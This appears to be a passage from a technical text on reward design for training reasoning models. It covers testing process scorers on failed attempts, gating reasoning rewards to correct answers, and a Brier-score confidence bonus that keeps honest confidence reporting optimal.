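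The more careful methods depend on whether the scorer can distinguish sound from unsound reasoning in failed attempts. A developer can test this in advance on a sample of failed attempts in which people have marked the first error. If the scorer does little better than chance, or gives higher scores to fluent proofs with a false assumption, it is safer to reward reasoning only in successful attempts. The sample should come from problems as hard as those the model will fail in training, because scorers tend to be least reliable on them.

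Whether gating is a good choice also depends on what happens to failed attempts after training. If a program tests every answer and discards the failures, nobody will rely on their reasoning, and gating loses little except faster learning on hard problems. But if people read the reasoning and have no answer key, they will see the failures too. A model that reasons carefully up to its first mistake is then more useful than one that doesn't, even if both score the same on a test.

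A confidence reward works with either choice because it needs only the answer key. If a developer adds the Brier term to a gated reward with bonus weight $b$ and an average process score of $s$ in successful attempts, and the process score ignores the stated confidence, the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. That expected reward is $p^2 + b\,p\,s$. The model still gets no credit for the reasoning behind a wrong answer, but it has a reason to report its doubts about the answer.
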